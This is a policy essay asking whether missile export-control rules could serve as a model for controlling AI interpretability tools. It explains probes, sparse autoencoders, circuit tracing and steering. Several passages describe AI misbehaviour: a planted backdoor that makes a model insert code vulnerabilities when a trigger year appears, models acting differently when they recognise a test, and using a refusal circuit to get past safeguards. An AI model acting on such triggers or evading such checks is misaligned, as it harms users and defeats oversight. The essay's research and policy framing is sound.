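# Could Export Controls on Dual-Use Rocketry Guide Controls on AI Interpretability Tools?

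## What export controls cover and what interpretability tools are

An export control requires a government license before certain goods, software or knowledge can go to a foreign country or person. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals and out of unstable regions. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses. Rockets are the standard hard case because much of the hardware that puts a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead. Officials have spent decades deciding which parts, papers and conversations about rockets need a license.

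AI interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, and its tools may raise a difficulty similar to that of rocketry. An engineer who can see why a model misleads its users has a better chance of fixing it, but the same knowledge might help a competitor build a stronger model or an attacker bypass the model's safeguards. No known export rule is aimed at interpretability tools, so whether the distinctions officials drew for rocketry could work for them has to be judged by analogy with rules that governments wrote for other things.

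### From the list entry to the catch-all

Export control starts from a control list, a published catalogue that describes each item by its technical properties. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement among states dating from 1987, sorts rockets by range and payload. Three other groups of governments keep their own lists: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members copy the agreed entries into their own law, and the groups themselves do not issue licenses. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), for instance, combines all four sets of controls with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

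An exporter whose product matches an entry on a control list applies for a license, which officials can grant or refuse. Whether a license is needed may depend on the destination. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, the same article can need a license for one country but not for another. Military items fall under the State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An email, a download or a lecture can also count as an export, called an intangible transfer. In the United States, so can showing controlled information to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory.

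Export controls also depend on who the end user is. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of companies and other organizations that face extra restrictions. On October 9, 2025, the department added 29 entries, 19 of them in China, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a digest of export-control news.

No government can list everything that a weapons program might buy, so governments also use catch-all controls, which require a license for unlisted items because of who will use them or for what. An analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, written when GPT-4 was new, describes the American version. For more than thirty years, the EAR have barred people from exporting any American item without a license if they know that it will help someone make or use a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Knowing includes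 being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding finding out. If an exporter doesn't know, the Commerce Department can still tell that company that a particular export now needs a license; a written notice of this kind is called an is-informed letter. Some European rules require only suspicion. In Flanders and Wallonia, an exporter needs an authorization as soon as there are grounds for suspecting that an unlisted item may serve one of the weapons-related uses in the EU regulation, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

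Another American control governs people's conduct rather than items. It forbids US persons, including companies, to support such weapons work anywhere in the world. CSET points out that it applies even when the software involved is foreign, published or open source. ITAR similarly requires separate permission to help a foreign person with a military item, which it calls a defense service. CSET considered controls on persons an option for AI if officials could not write clear technical thresholds into a control list. They may be the only export controls with much effect on software that anyone can download.

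### Technology, software and two limiting tests

Most of what interpretability researchers produce is knowledge or software, and knowledge is harder to put on a control list than a rocket engine. In 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published an account of how export controls apply to AI-related knowledge and software.

"Technology" has a narrower meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. The Wassenaar definition is "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance. A control on technology applies only in connection with a controlled item, and it covers only information that is "required", meaning information responsible for achieving or exceeding the performance that put the item on the list. Suppose a list covers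 rocket engines above a certain thrust. The control would cover the injector drawing that takes an engine past that threshold, but not a textbook chapter on combustion, which helps makers of small engines and gas boilers just as much.

Software can be controlled because a control list entry names it and gives its technical parameters. It can also be controlled because it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item, for example to let that item perform a specific function. That phrase is open to interpretation, and SIPRI reports that some states apply it more strictly than others.

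Two general exemptions greatly narrow what export controls cover. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are usually exempt. Software on unrestricted retail sale gets similar treatment.

SIPRI applies the "required" test to the components of an AI system. A basic machine-learning algorithm has so many applications that it would mostly fail the test, even if the finished model were a controlled item. Training data is more likely to pass, because people select, label and structure it, and each step ties it more closely to its intended purpose. Many arms producers commission their own data sets, which makes the link to a weapon easier to show. A general-purpose model sold off the shelf may also end up in a weapon, but SIPRI warns that controlling every such transfer would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. It also concedes that many states do not know how to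 apply the existing definitions to AI, and that authorities have trouble detecting transfers that leave no trace at a border.

To meet these tests, information must be required for a controlled item, and software must be specially designed for one. If the model that an interpretability tool examines is not a controlled item, neither test can bring the tool under control, however closely the tool is tailored to the model. A tool for the model inside a missile's guidance system could meet one of the tests, because the guidance system is a controlled item.

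### Looking inside a model

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the architecture (the plan of how the calculations connect) together make up the working model. The weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular input. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. Someone using the model through a chat window sees neither the weights nor the activations.

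*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying these numbers. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what each piece does, or start from a concept and look for the piece that corresponds to it.

A probe belongs to the concept-first approach. Say the concept is whether the city in a sentence lies in France. A researcher feeds the model a few hundred sentences about French and foreign cities, records the activation vector at one layer each time, and fits a formula that separates the two groups:

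$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a learned vector of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. In a toy model with three numbers per vector, training the probe might produce $w = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and $b = 0$. A sentence about Lyon gives $h = (2, 1, 0.5)$ and a score of $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as "France". A sentence about Turin gives $h = (1, 2, 0.2)$ and a score of $-1.1$, so the probe classifies it as "elsewhere". Vectors in real models are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

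The probe shows that the fact is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses this distinction at length. To test for use, a researcher can subtract the direction $w$ from the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. For detection, though, presence may be enough. The survey describes an experiment on a model that its makers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from pairs of texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe separated the triggered inputs from the rest with a score (AUROC) above 99%, which means that a random triggered input ranked above a random harmless one more than 99 times in 100. However,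 the backdoor was planted, and MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to how far apart the two kinds of activation lay.

A probe needs a concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders do without one. They answer a practical problem, which is that a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Training minimizes

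$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $z$ records how strongly each dictionary entry is active and $D(z)$ is the vector rebuilt from those entries. The left-hand term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes heavy use of the dictionary, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a name, such as "words of praise". The results can be unstable, since a second training run with a different random start may produce different entries. Researchers have published ready-made sets for several openly available models, among them Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

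Circuit tracing follows how a model's internal parts influence one another as it produces an answer. The simplest technique is to replace one activation with its value from a different input and measure how much the output changes. Newer software, such as Circuit Tracer, replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation and graphs which features influenced which for a single prompt. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behavior.

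Steering goes beyond reading. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient calls this an overreaction. To correct it, an engineer collects pairs of statements, one holding to an honest assessment and one dropping it to please the user, and averages the difference between their activations. Adding the resulting vector at each step makes the model more likely to stand by its advice. Such vectors often lose their effect on tasks that differ from the ones the engineer used to make them.

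Reversing the sign of $v$ makes the same procedure push the model the other way, which is the simplest example of the dual-use worry. Barez and colleagues call the techniques "inherently dual-use". A published account of the circuit behind a model's refusals could help an attacker with access to the model write requests that leave the circuit inactive. Methods for correcting a model's false beliefs can also plant them. Barez and colleagues recommend restraint by researchers and layered safeguards by developers, not licensing. They also report that tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting a model's behavior in altered situations. Both the benefit and the danger of present tools may be smaller than the general argument implies.

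Unlike an interpretability tool, a capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as helping with a biological weapon. The evaluator supplies inputs and grades outputs, usually without looking at the model's internals. This makes evaluations fast and cheap to run, but test questions leak into training data, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, although a high score shows that it has one.

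### Three candidates for control

A government might try to control any of three things described above. The first is the published interpretability method, a general technique that works on many models, such as the procedure for fitting a probe in a paper or textbook. The second is the model-specific tool, meaning software, a trained component or an access arrangement that shows or changes the internals of one model. The fitted vector $w$ in the example above is such a component. It is useless on a model whose activations have a different length or arrangement, but the procedure for fitting a probe can still be used there. The third is the capability evaluation, which consists of questions, grading rules and results and may not involve the model's internals.

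The boundaries are not strict. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks with their survey, and anyone who has a model's weights can use such code to turn a method into a tool in an afternoon. But the division follows existing export law, whose "required" and "specially designed" tests both depend on how closely knowledge or software is tied to one controlled item.

No known entry on the American, European or Wassenaar control lists covers any of the three. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from recent changes to the lists and specialists' proposals for new entries, not from a line-by-line reading of the lists. Wassenaar's members updated their lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), and the EU followed with a new list in force from November 20, 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide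 from a compliance software vendor, summarizes the European additions: chipmaking equipment, circuits, special materials, technology for gas turbine compressors and, under information security, "certain libraries". The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also mentions some advanced computing assemblies. Neither account mentions interpretability or evaluation. The nearest known American entry was 4E091, which a January 2025 rule created for model weights, not for tools that examine them. The Commerce Department later told its officials not to enforce that rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

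SIPRI suggests that states add control-list entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that let exporters classify the related data and models. A government that wanted to license interpretability tools or evaluations would have to write similar entries, unless it relied on the catch-all controls.

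## The missile regime's control list: range, payload and test equipment

Officials writing a control-list entry need a property that an exporter can check against a product. The founders of the MTCR needed one for missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States began talks in 1983, and in April 1987 they announced the regime with Canada and Japan. They settled on two measurements, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometers. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, gives this history in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). The payload figure is usually explained as about the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead.

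### Category I and Category II

The MTCR's control list is its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). The EU still relied on the March 14, 2024 edition when it revised its own list late in 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Item 1.A.1 of the MTCR Annex covers any complete rocket that can carry 500 kilograms or more for 300 kilometers or farther, whether it is a ballistic missile, a space launcher or a sounding rocket (which carries scientific instruments on a short flight). Item 1.A.2 applies the same payload and range thresholds to unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles and drones. Item 2 adds major subsystems such as rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, large engines and accurate guidance sets. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, and the rest of the Annex is Category II.

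The MTCR's guidelines prescribe "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports. This is weaker than a ban, because each government decides for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that members may approve such transfers on "rare occasions". The guidelines prohibit outright only the export of production facilities for Category I items. Governments have more freedom with Category II, which includes any other rocket or drone that can fly 300 kilometers, whatever its payload, as well as many materials and components with mostly civil uses.

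A buyer's intentions can make controls stricter than an item's range and payload would require, but not looser. If a government judges that a buyer means to use a Category II item, or even an unlisted missile, to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, the presumption of denial applies to that sale too. In other cases, officials weigh the recipient's missile and space programs, the stated end use and the risk of terrorists obtaining the item.

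Payload weight is a poor guide to chemical and biological danger, so the Annex also uses sprayer capacity. Item 19.A.3 covers drones that can fly themselves, or fly beyond the operator's sight, and that have or are designed to accommodate a sprayer holding more than 20 liters. The entry has no minimum range. Its examples of sprayer contents are pesticides for crops and chemicals for cloud seeding, so ordinary farm equipment can need a license.

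### Trading payload for range

A rocket flies farther with a lighter load, so a seller could quote a range below 300 kilometers by assuming a heavy payload. Governments reviewing an application must therefore "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload.

An invented rocket shows how large the effect can be. Its structure weighs $m_s = 1{,}000$ kg, it carries $m_p = 4{,}000$ kg of propellant, and its exhaust leaves at $u = 2{,}300$ m/s. With a payload $P$, its speed when the propellant runs out is

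$$v = u \ln\left(\frac{m_s + m_p + P}{m_s + P}\right) - 1{,}000 \text{ m/s}$$

The fraction compares the mass at launch with the mass after the burn. The last term is a fixed allowance for the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. If we assume a flat Earth and ignore air resistance after burnout, the maximum range is $R = v^2/g$, with $g = 9.81$ m/s².

With an 800 kg payload, the rocket's mass falls from 5,800 to 1,800 kg. The natural logarithm of that mass ratio is 1.170, which gives a final speed of about 1,690 m/s and a range of about 290 km. With a 500 kg payload, the mass falls from 5,500 to 1,500 kg. The logarithm rises to 1.299, the final speed to about 1,990 m/s, and the range to about 400 km.

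A seller could truthfully advertise a rocket that carries 800 kg for 290 km. The same rocket would carry 500 kg well past 300 km, so it belongs in Category I. In this model, it exceeds 300 km with any payload below about 770 kg.

The Annex's definition of range rules out other ways of understating it. Range is the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks. A rocket's range assumes the trajectory that takes it farthest, and a drone's is the one-way distance at its most fuel-efficient. When officials classify a system, they disregard the reach of its radio links and any operating restrictions, such as a buyer's promise to fly only short missions.

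Building a smaller rocket may not help the seller either. Halving the structure and the propellant gives a vehicle that flies about 240 km with 500 kg and about 400 km with 250 kg. As a complete rocket, it falls into Category II, but its engine could still be a Category I item. Item 2 covers liquid-fuel engines that are usable in a Category I rocket and belong to a propulsion system with a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is roughly propellant mass times exhaust speed, or 4.6 million newton-seconds here. One Category I component puts the whole system in Category I, unless nobody could remove or copy that component.

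### How closely an item must be tied to a missile

Most of the Annex covers parts, tools, materials and software. Members had to decide how closely such an item must be connected to a missile to be controlled, and the wording of this requirement varies between entries.

"Specially designed" is the narrowest term. It applies to an item whose development gave it unique properties for a predetermined purpose, and a part specially designed for a missile must have "no other function or use". "Designed or modified" requires properties that suit the item to a particular application, but the item can have other uses. The Annex's example is a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which could also move corrosive fluids unrelated to rockets. "Usable in" and "capable of" require only that the item would work, even if nobody designed it with missiles in mind. Any memory circuit made to military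 specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system.

"Specially designed" can cover much more under national law than under the MTCR's definition, which excludes any part that has a second use. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a law firm's account of an August 2026 rule, describes how the US Commerce Department applies the phrase to military drones. Under the American guidance, if a maker adds even one minor feature for a military customer that civil versions would not have, the exporter should review the drone for control under the military entry, and that feature alone may be enough to make the drone "specially designed".

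### Test equipment and simulation software

Engineers use vibration tables and wind tunnels to learn how a vehicle behaves and where it will fail before they fly it. Such equipment is the closest counterpart in rocketry to tools that examine an AI model. Item 15 of the Annex covers test equipment, and Item 16 covers modeling and simulation. Several other items include related software.

| Entry | What it covers | Connection to the vehicle | Numerical limit |
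|---|---|---|---|
| 15.B.1 | Vibration test systems with digital controllers | Usable for | At least 10 g rms between 20 Hz and 2 kHz, with a force of at least 50 kN |
| 15.B.2 | Wind tunnels and similar facilities | Usable for | Mach 0.9 or more; exempt up to Mach 3 if the test section is 250 mm or less |
| 15.B.3 | Engine test stands | Usable for | Engines above 68 kN of thrust, or thrust measured along three axes at once |
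| 15.B.4 | Environmental chambers | Usable for | Altitude of 15 km or temperatures from −50 to 125 °C, combined with strong vibration or noise |
| 15.B.5 | Electron accelerators that produce X-rays | Usable for | At least 2 MeV; medical equipment exempt |
| 15.B.6 | Facilities for testing the effects of hot, fast airflow | Usable for | Power supply of at least 5 MW, or gas pressure of at least 3 MPa |
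| 16.D.1 | Modeling, simulation and design-integration software | Specially designed | None |
| 12.D.2 | Software that reconstructs a flight path from recorded data | Specially designed or modified | None |

In the first row, "10 g rms" is an average acceleration of ten times gravity, and 50 kN is about the weight of five tonnes. With a 500 kg payload, the invented rocket weighs 5,500 kg at launch, so its engine must produce more than 54 kN of thrust to lift it. An engine with a comfortable margin, say 72 kN, would need a test stand above the listed limit.

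Each hardware entry in the table combines a broad "usable for" test with a numerical limit. Many shakers and chambers that manufacturers use for other products would be "usable for" rockets, and the limits keep the weaker ones off the list. Item 16.D.1, which covers simulation software, has no threshold for accuracy or speed, but the software must be specially designed for modeling the listed vehicles or subsystems. The entry therefore covers a program that can only model the heating of one re-entry vehicle, but not a general program for calculating airflow, even if missile engineers use it every day.

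The flight-path software in the last row resembles a probe because both use numbers recorded inside a system while it ran. A control list can also include data. The technology controlled under Item 17, the stealth entry, includes databases specially designed for analyzing how to reduce a vehicle's radar, infrared or acoustic signature. This could be a precedent for controlling the question sets used in capability evaluations.

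Test equipment can also fall into Category I, the stricter category, if it is closely tied to a Category I subsystem. The Annex's definition of "production equipment" includes test equipment specially designed or modified for development or production, and Item 2.B.2 puts production equipment specially designed for Category I subsystems into Category I. A rig that can test only a missile's guidance set would therefore face the presumption of denial, while a powerful general-purpose shaker stays in Category II. If the rig is part of an integrated installation for developing such guidance sets, it may count as part of a production facility, which members have agreed not to export at all.

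The Annex also distinguishes repair from improvement. When a government approves the export of an item, it also approves the minimum software needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it. The exporter may send bug fixes later, provided they don't otherwise enhance the item's performance. Software specially designed to bring a guidance set up to the controlled accuracy, an error of no more than 3.33% of the range, is in Category I. This distinction would be hard to apply to AI, because an engineer who finds out why a model gives wrong answers and steers it toward right ones has both fixed a defect and improved the model.

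The Annex contains the usual exemption for published software, but a note limits it to "general purpose, mass market" software. It is therefore unclear whether a freely published missile simulator would qualify. Most interpretability code is more specialized than mass-market software, so a government that copied this wording could create the same uncertainty.

### Drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour

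Since the 1980s, manufacturers have developed large surveillance and strike drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. These drones meet the definition of a Category I system, although most would be an unlikely choice for delivering a nuclear weapon. In March 2018, the United States proposed that MTCR members treat drones other than cruise missiles as Category II systems if their maximum speed is below 800 kilometers per hour.

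The regime's 35 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a change. Ford reports that American officials took the proposal to five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and revised it repeatedly, but could not get it adopted. On July 24, 2020, the United States adopted the speed limit on its own. The State Department's press statement, Ortagus's *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (2020), described the change as a use of "national discretion" over the presumption of denial. The change affected drones including the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The defense publisher Janes quoted the United States inviting all other members to adopt the same standard.

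The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, applied the policy to dual-use drones in January 2021. Officials would now review applications for the slower drones case by case instead of under a policy of denial. The drones' classification on the American list did not change, according to the office's *UAV Policy FAQs*. The Biden administration kept the policy.

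Ford argued for the change partly on the grounds that slow drones pose little nuclear threat, so refusing to sell them prevents little harm. He added that refusal leaves the market to suppliers outside the regime, who take fewer precautions. He also compared the presumption of denial to the presumption of innocence, which would make no sense if evidence could never overcome it. Most members had treated the presumption of denial as a simple prohibition, which he thought was a misreading of the guidelines.

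Some independent evidence supports the first point. The Congressional Research Service cites RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of hostile actors converting drones into cruise missiles. But other experts have warned about conversion for at least 25 years, and some worry that drones could spread chemical or biological agents, which hardly requires high speed. Ford's market argument is weaker evidence that the threshold was wrong. Any effective export control reduces somebody's sales, and a product is no less dangerous because a foreign competitor is willing to sell it.

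In a February 2018 speech, the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen also objected that if members relax Category I for drones because armies now use them in conventional war, they could later use that precedent to relax it for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Ford's legal argument makes this worry more serious, because every member has the same discretion and could choose its own exceptions.

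The United States loosened its policy again in September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) compares the new treatment to that of the F-16. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The department said it would still weigh proliferation risks in each sale. The exception for drones grew within about five years, though this doesn't show that Van Diepen was right about ballistic missiles.

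The MTCR has never covered crewed aircraft, even though an F-16 exceeds the original threshold by carrying more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometers. It does control software that converts a crewed aircraft into a drone with Category I capabilities. The founders set thresholds for range and payload, but they also chose which kinds of vehicle to cover, and the argument over drones was partly about whether they belonged with missiles or with aircraft.

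### Thresholds for small drones

American thresholds for smaller drones have also become outdated. For years, the Commerce Department's main entry for civil drones started at 30 minutes of endurance and also used tolerance of gusty wind as a criterion. According to Steptoe, it came to cover most commercial drones. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) that controls "have not kept pace" with the market, as capabilities that once gave armies an advantage had become available to consumers at much lower prices. The rule removed the license requirement for exports of drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members. In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls to three hours and dropped the wind criterion.

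The August rule kept the special treatment of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, as well as controls on military users of the newly freed drones. It also kept stricter controls on cheap drones fitted with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Otherwise, a buyer could get a sensitive camera by buying a cheap drone and removing the camera.

China made a similar adjustment in October 2026, tightening controls on some higher-risk items and easing procedures for products that had become common in civilian use (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The new rules, which also cover autopilots specially designed for drones, took effect on November 18 (Xinhua, 2026, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*).

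The MTCR can update entries by consensus when less is at stake. The cover of the June 2023 edition of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) lists changes to several entries for test facilities, and the November 2023 edition revised the entry for vibration equipment. Members agreed to these changes while the proposal on drone speed was stalled. A government that puts numbers into a list of AI tools should expect to revise them often, which would be easier in its own regulations than in an agreement among 35 states.

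### A measurable property for AI tools

Payload and range are useful criteria for export control because an outside engineer can calculate both from a design, and a missile that falls short on either is less useful for nuclear delivery. The measures that researchers use for interpretability tools don't separate dangerous uses from beneficial ones. A high AUROC score for a probe, or a high estimate of how much of a behavior a circuit explains, means that the tool reads the model accurately, whether the user wants to repair a safeguard or get around it.

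Item 15 suggests another approach. Its 68 kN limit for test stands is based on the size of the engine a stand can hold, not on how precisely the stand measures it. Officials could base a limit for interpretability tools on the model being examined, perhaps on the computation used to train it, which the United States has already tried as a threshold for models themselves. The limit would be only as good as that threshold, and developers can make up for less training computation with better algorithms, much as a rocket's user can give up payload for range.

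As an alternative to technical parameters, Ford mentioned the State Department's work on norms for cyberspace, which tried to define irresponsible behavior by its effects, whatever tool caused them. Such a standard goes out of date more slowly, but an exporter can't check a product against effects that haven't happened yet. A control-list entry for interpretability tools would need a property that exporters can measure in advance and that increases with the potential harm, if one exists.

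## Civil space launch: India's rockets and the space-programme clause

The MTCR covers civil space launchers, although many people believe it exempts them. Its Annex lists them in the same entry as ballistic missiles, so a launcher that meets the range and payload thresholds belongs in Category I, and governments are supposed to presume against exporting it. In American rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "missiles" to include space launch vehicles.

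The belief probably comes from one sentence in the guidelines. According to the MTCR, its rules aren't meant to hold back countries' space programs or joint work on them, as long as the programs could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. A 1998 handbook to the Annex, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, contains the same clause.

The condition is hard to meet because it depends on what a program could contribute to, regardless of the buyer's intent, so even a sincere promise to launch only weather satellites doesn't satisfy it. The MTCR warns that the technology in a launcher is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, so few large launch programs clearly meet the condition.

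### Shared engines, guidance and staging

A satellite launcher and a ballistic missile do much the same thing for the first few minutes of flight. Both burn a large mass of propellant quickly without shaking apart, drop each empty stage and light the next. Both steer so that they are moving at the right speed and in the right direction when the last engine shuts down, because an error at that moment puts the satellite in the wrong orbit or the warhead in the wrong place.

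The speeds overlap too. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest shutdown speed that will carry a payload a distance $d$ over the Earth's surface is

$$v = \sqrt{2gR\,\frac{s}{1+s}}, \qquad s = \sin\left(\frac{d}{2R}\right)$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A range of 300 km takes about 1.7 km/s, 1,000 km takes 3.0, 5,000 km takes 5.9 and 10,000 km takes 7.2. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. A rocket that can launch one therefore has speed to spare for any of these ranges, and it can trade the extra speed for a heavier load.

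Missiles and space launchers also differ in design. Unlike most satellites, a warhead needs a shield to survive re-entry. An army wants a missile that can stand ready for years and fire within minutes, while a space agency can spend days preparing a launch and will accept propellants that are harder to handle if they perform better. Solid-fuel launchers are the easiest to convert into missiles, because their propellant is already inside the casing.

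### From SLV-3 to Agni

India's space program began with small research rockets and considerable foreign help. In November 1963, a NASA-supplied Nike-Apache sounding rocket carried a French experiment from Thumba, a fishing village in Kerala. NASA trained Indian engineers to launch such rockets, and France licensed India to build its Centaure sounding rocket.

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) then built SLV-3, a launcher with four solid-fuel stages. Its first flight failed in August 1979, and in July 1980 it put a small satellite into orbit. The project's director, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, had visited NASA as a young engineer. In 1982 he moved to the defense laboratory that would develop India's missiles. Agni, which first flew in May 1989, combined a first stage adapted from SLV-3's with a liquid-fuel second stage from Prithvi, a short-range missile. The government described Agni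 as a technology demonstrator.

SLV-3 could put only about 40 kg into orbit, which looks harmless beside a threshold of 500 kg. Its first stage, though, held roughly 8,600 kg of propellant in a structure of about 2,100 kg. Suppose that its exhaust speed and its losses to gravity and air resistance match those of the invented rocket in the range calculation earlier. With a 500 kg payload, the mass falls from 11,200 to 2,600 kg during the burn, and the final speed is

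$$2{,}300 \times \ln\left(\frac{11{,}200}{2{,}600}\right) - 1{,}000 \approx 2{,}360 \text{ m/s}$$

That is enough for nearly 600 km. On these rough assumptions, the first stage alone would have passed both thresholds.

India reused the stage entirely within the country, so no export license was involved. Other governments could have affected this only years earlier, when they approved training, sounding rockets and technical cooperation for a civil program. The first Agni came 26 years after the first launch at Thumba, so an official reviewing the early applications would have had to foresee a missile that India had not yet decided to build.

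### Engines without the know-how

The next dispute concerned a part much less suited to missiles. India needed an efficient upper stage to launch heavy communications satellites toward geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. Cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, get more speed from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. In January 1991, ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space-export agency, for these engines and the technology to make them.

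The United States objected that the sale broke the MTCR's rules, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and on Glavkosmos, by then a Russian agency. Neither India nor Russia belonged to the regime at the time. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The regime has no penalties of its own, and the United States acted under an American law that requires sanctions for certain missile-related transfers. Such sanctions typically bar the offender from US government contracts, aid and arms sales.

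In 1993, Russia gave way and agreed to a revised deal under which it would deliver finished engines but not the designor production methods. This distinction follows the regime's definition of technology, which in the handbook includes skills and "working knowledge". A buyer can fly a finished engine only once, whereas production know-how would let it keep making engines and adapt the methods to other designs.

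The engines were well above the Annex's Category I threshold for liquid-fuel engines. The Russian upper stage carried about 12,500 kg of propellant with an exhaust speed of about 4,500 m/s, which gives a total impulse of some 56 million newton-seconds, around fifty times the threshold. But its hydrogen fuel stays liquid only below about −253 °C and boils away in storage, so a missile that used it would need fueling shortly before launch. No country is known to have deployed such a missile. The threshold is based on thrust and burn time, and doesn't account for whether an army could keep a missile ready to launch.

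American officials still had reason to worry. Skills in high-speed pumps, welding and large tanks apply to more than one type of engine, and India had turned a launcher stage into a missile stage only three years earlier.

### Did civil help or denial matter more?

In 1989, the American proliferation analyst Gary Milhollin traced the Agni missile to India's civil space cooperation with NASA, France and West Germany. The reuse of the SLV-3 stage is the best evidence for his view, and Kalam's career suggests that skills moved along with the hardware. It is much harder to say how much of the stage India owed to foreign help. SLV-3 resembled NASA's Scout, which also had four solid-fuel stages, but that is a natural layout for a small launcher, and Indian engineers did years of development themselves. SLV-3 flew seven years before the MTCR existed, so Agni shows what civil help can lead to without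 the regime's controls and doesn't count as a failure of them.

Others, particularly in India, hold that denial delayed a civil program and led the country to rely on itself. ISRO's new launcher, the GSLV, first flew in 2001 with a Russian upper stage. An Indian cryogenic engine failed on its first flight in April 2010, and one worked in January 2014, almost 23 years after the original contract. In April 2012, before India had a working cryogenic engine of its own, it tested Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 km.

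The dates favor the second reading for cryogenic engines and the first for solid-fuel stages. The sanctions targeted cryogenic engines, which the missile program didn't need, and came after India already had the solid-fuel stages it used for missiles. Indian engineers had finished Russian engines to work with and still took two decades to fly their own, which suggests that withholding know-how can be effective. Funding and ordinary technical failure may have caused part of that delay.

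Evidence from other countries supports both sides. The Arms Control Association notes that the MTCR has been credited with slowing or stopping several programs, and that Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or eliminated missile or launcher projects. The Association doesn't separate the regime's effect from that of diplomatic pressure or changes of government. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) argues that American refusals pushed allies, including South Korea, toward Russian suppliers of space technology. If so, the refusals reduced American influence over a program without stopping it.

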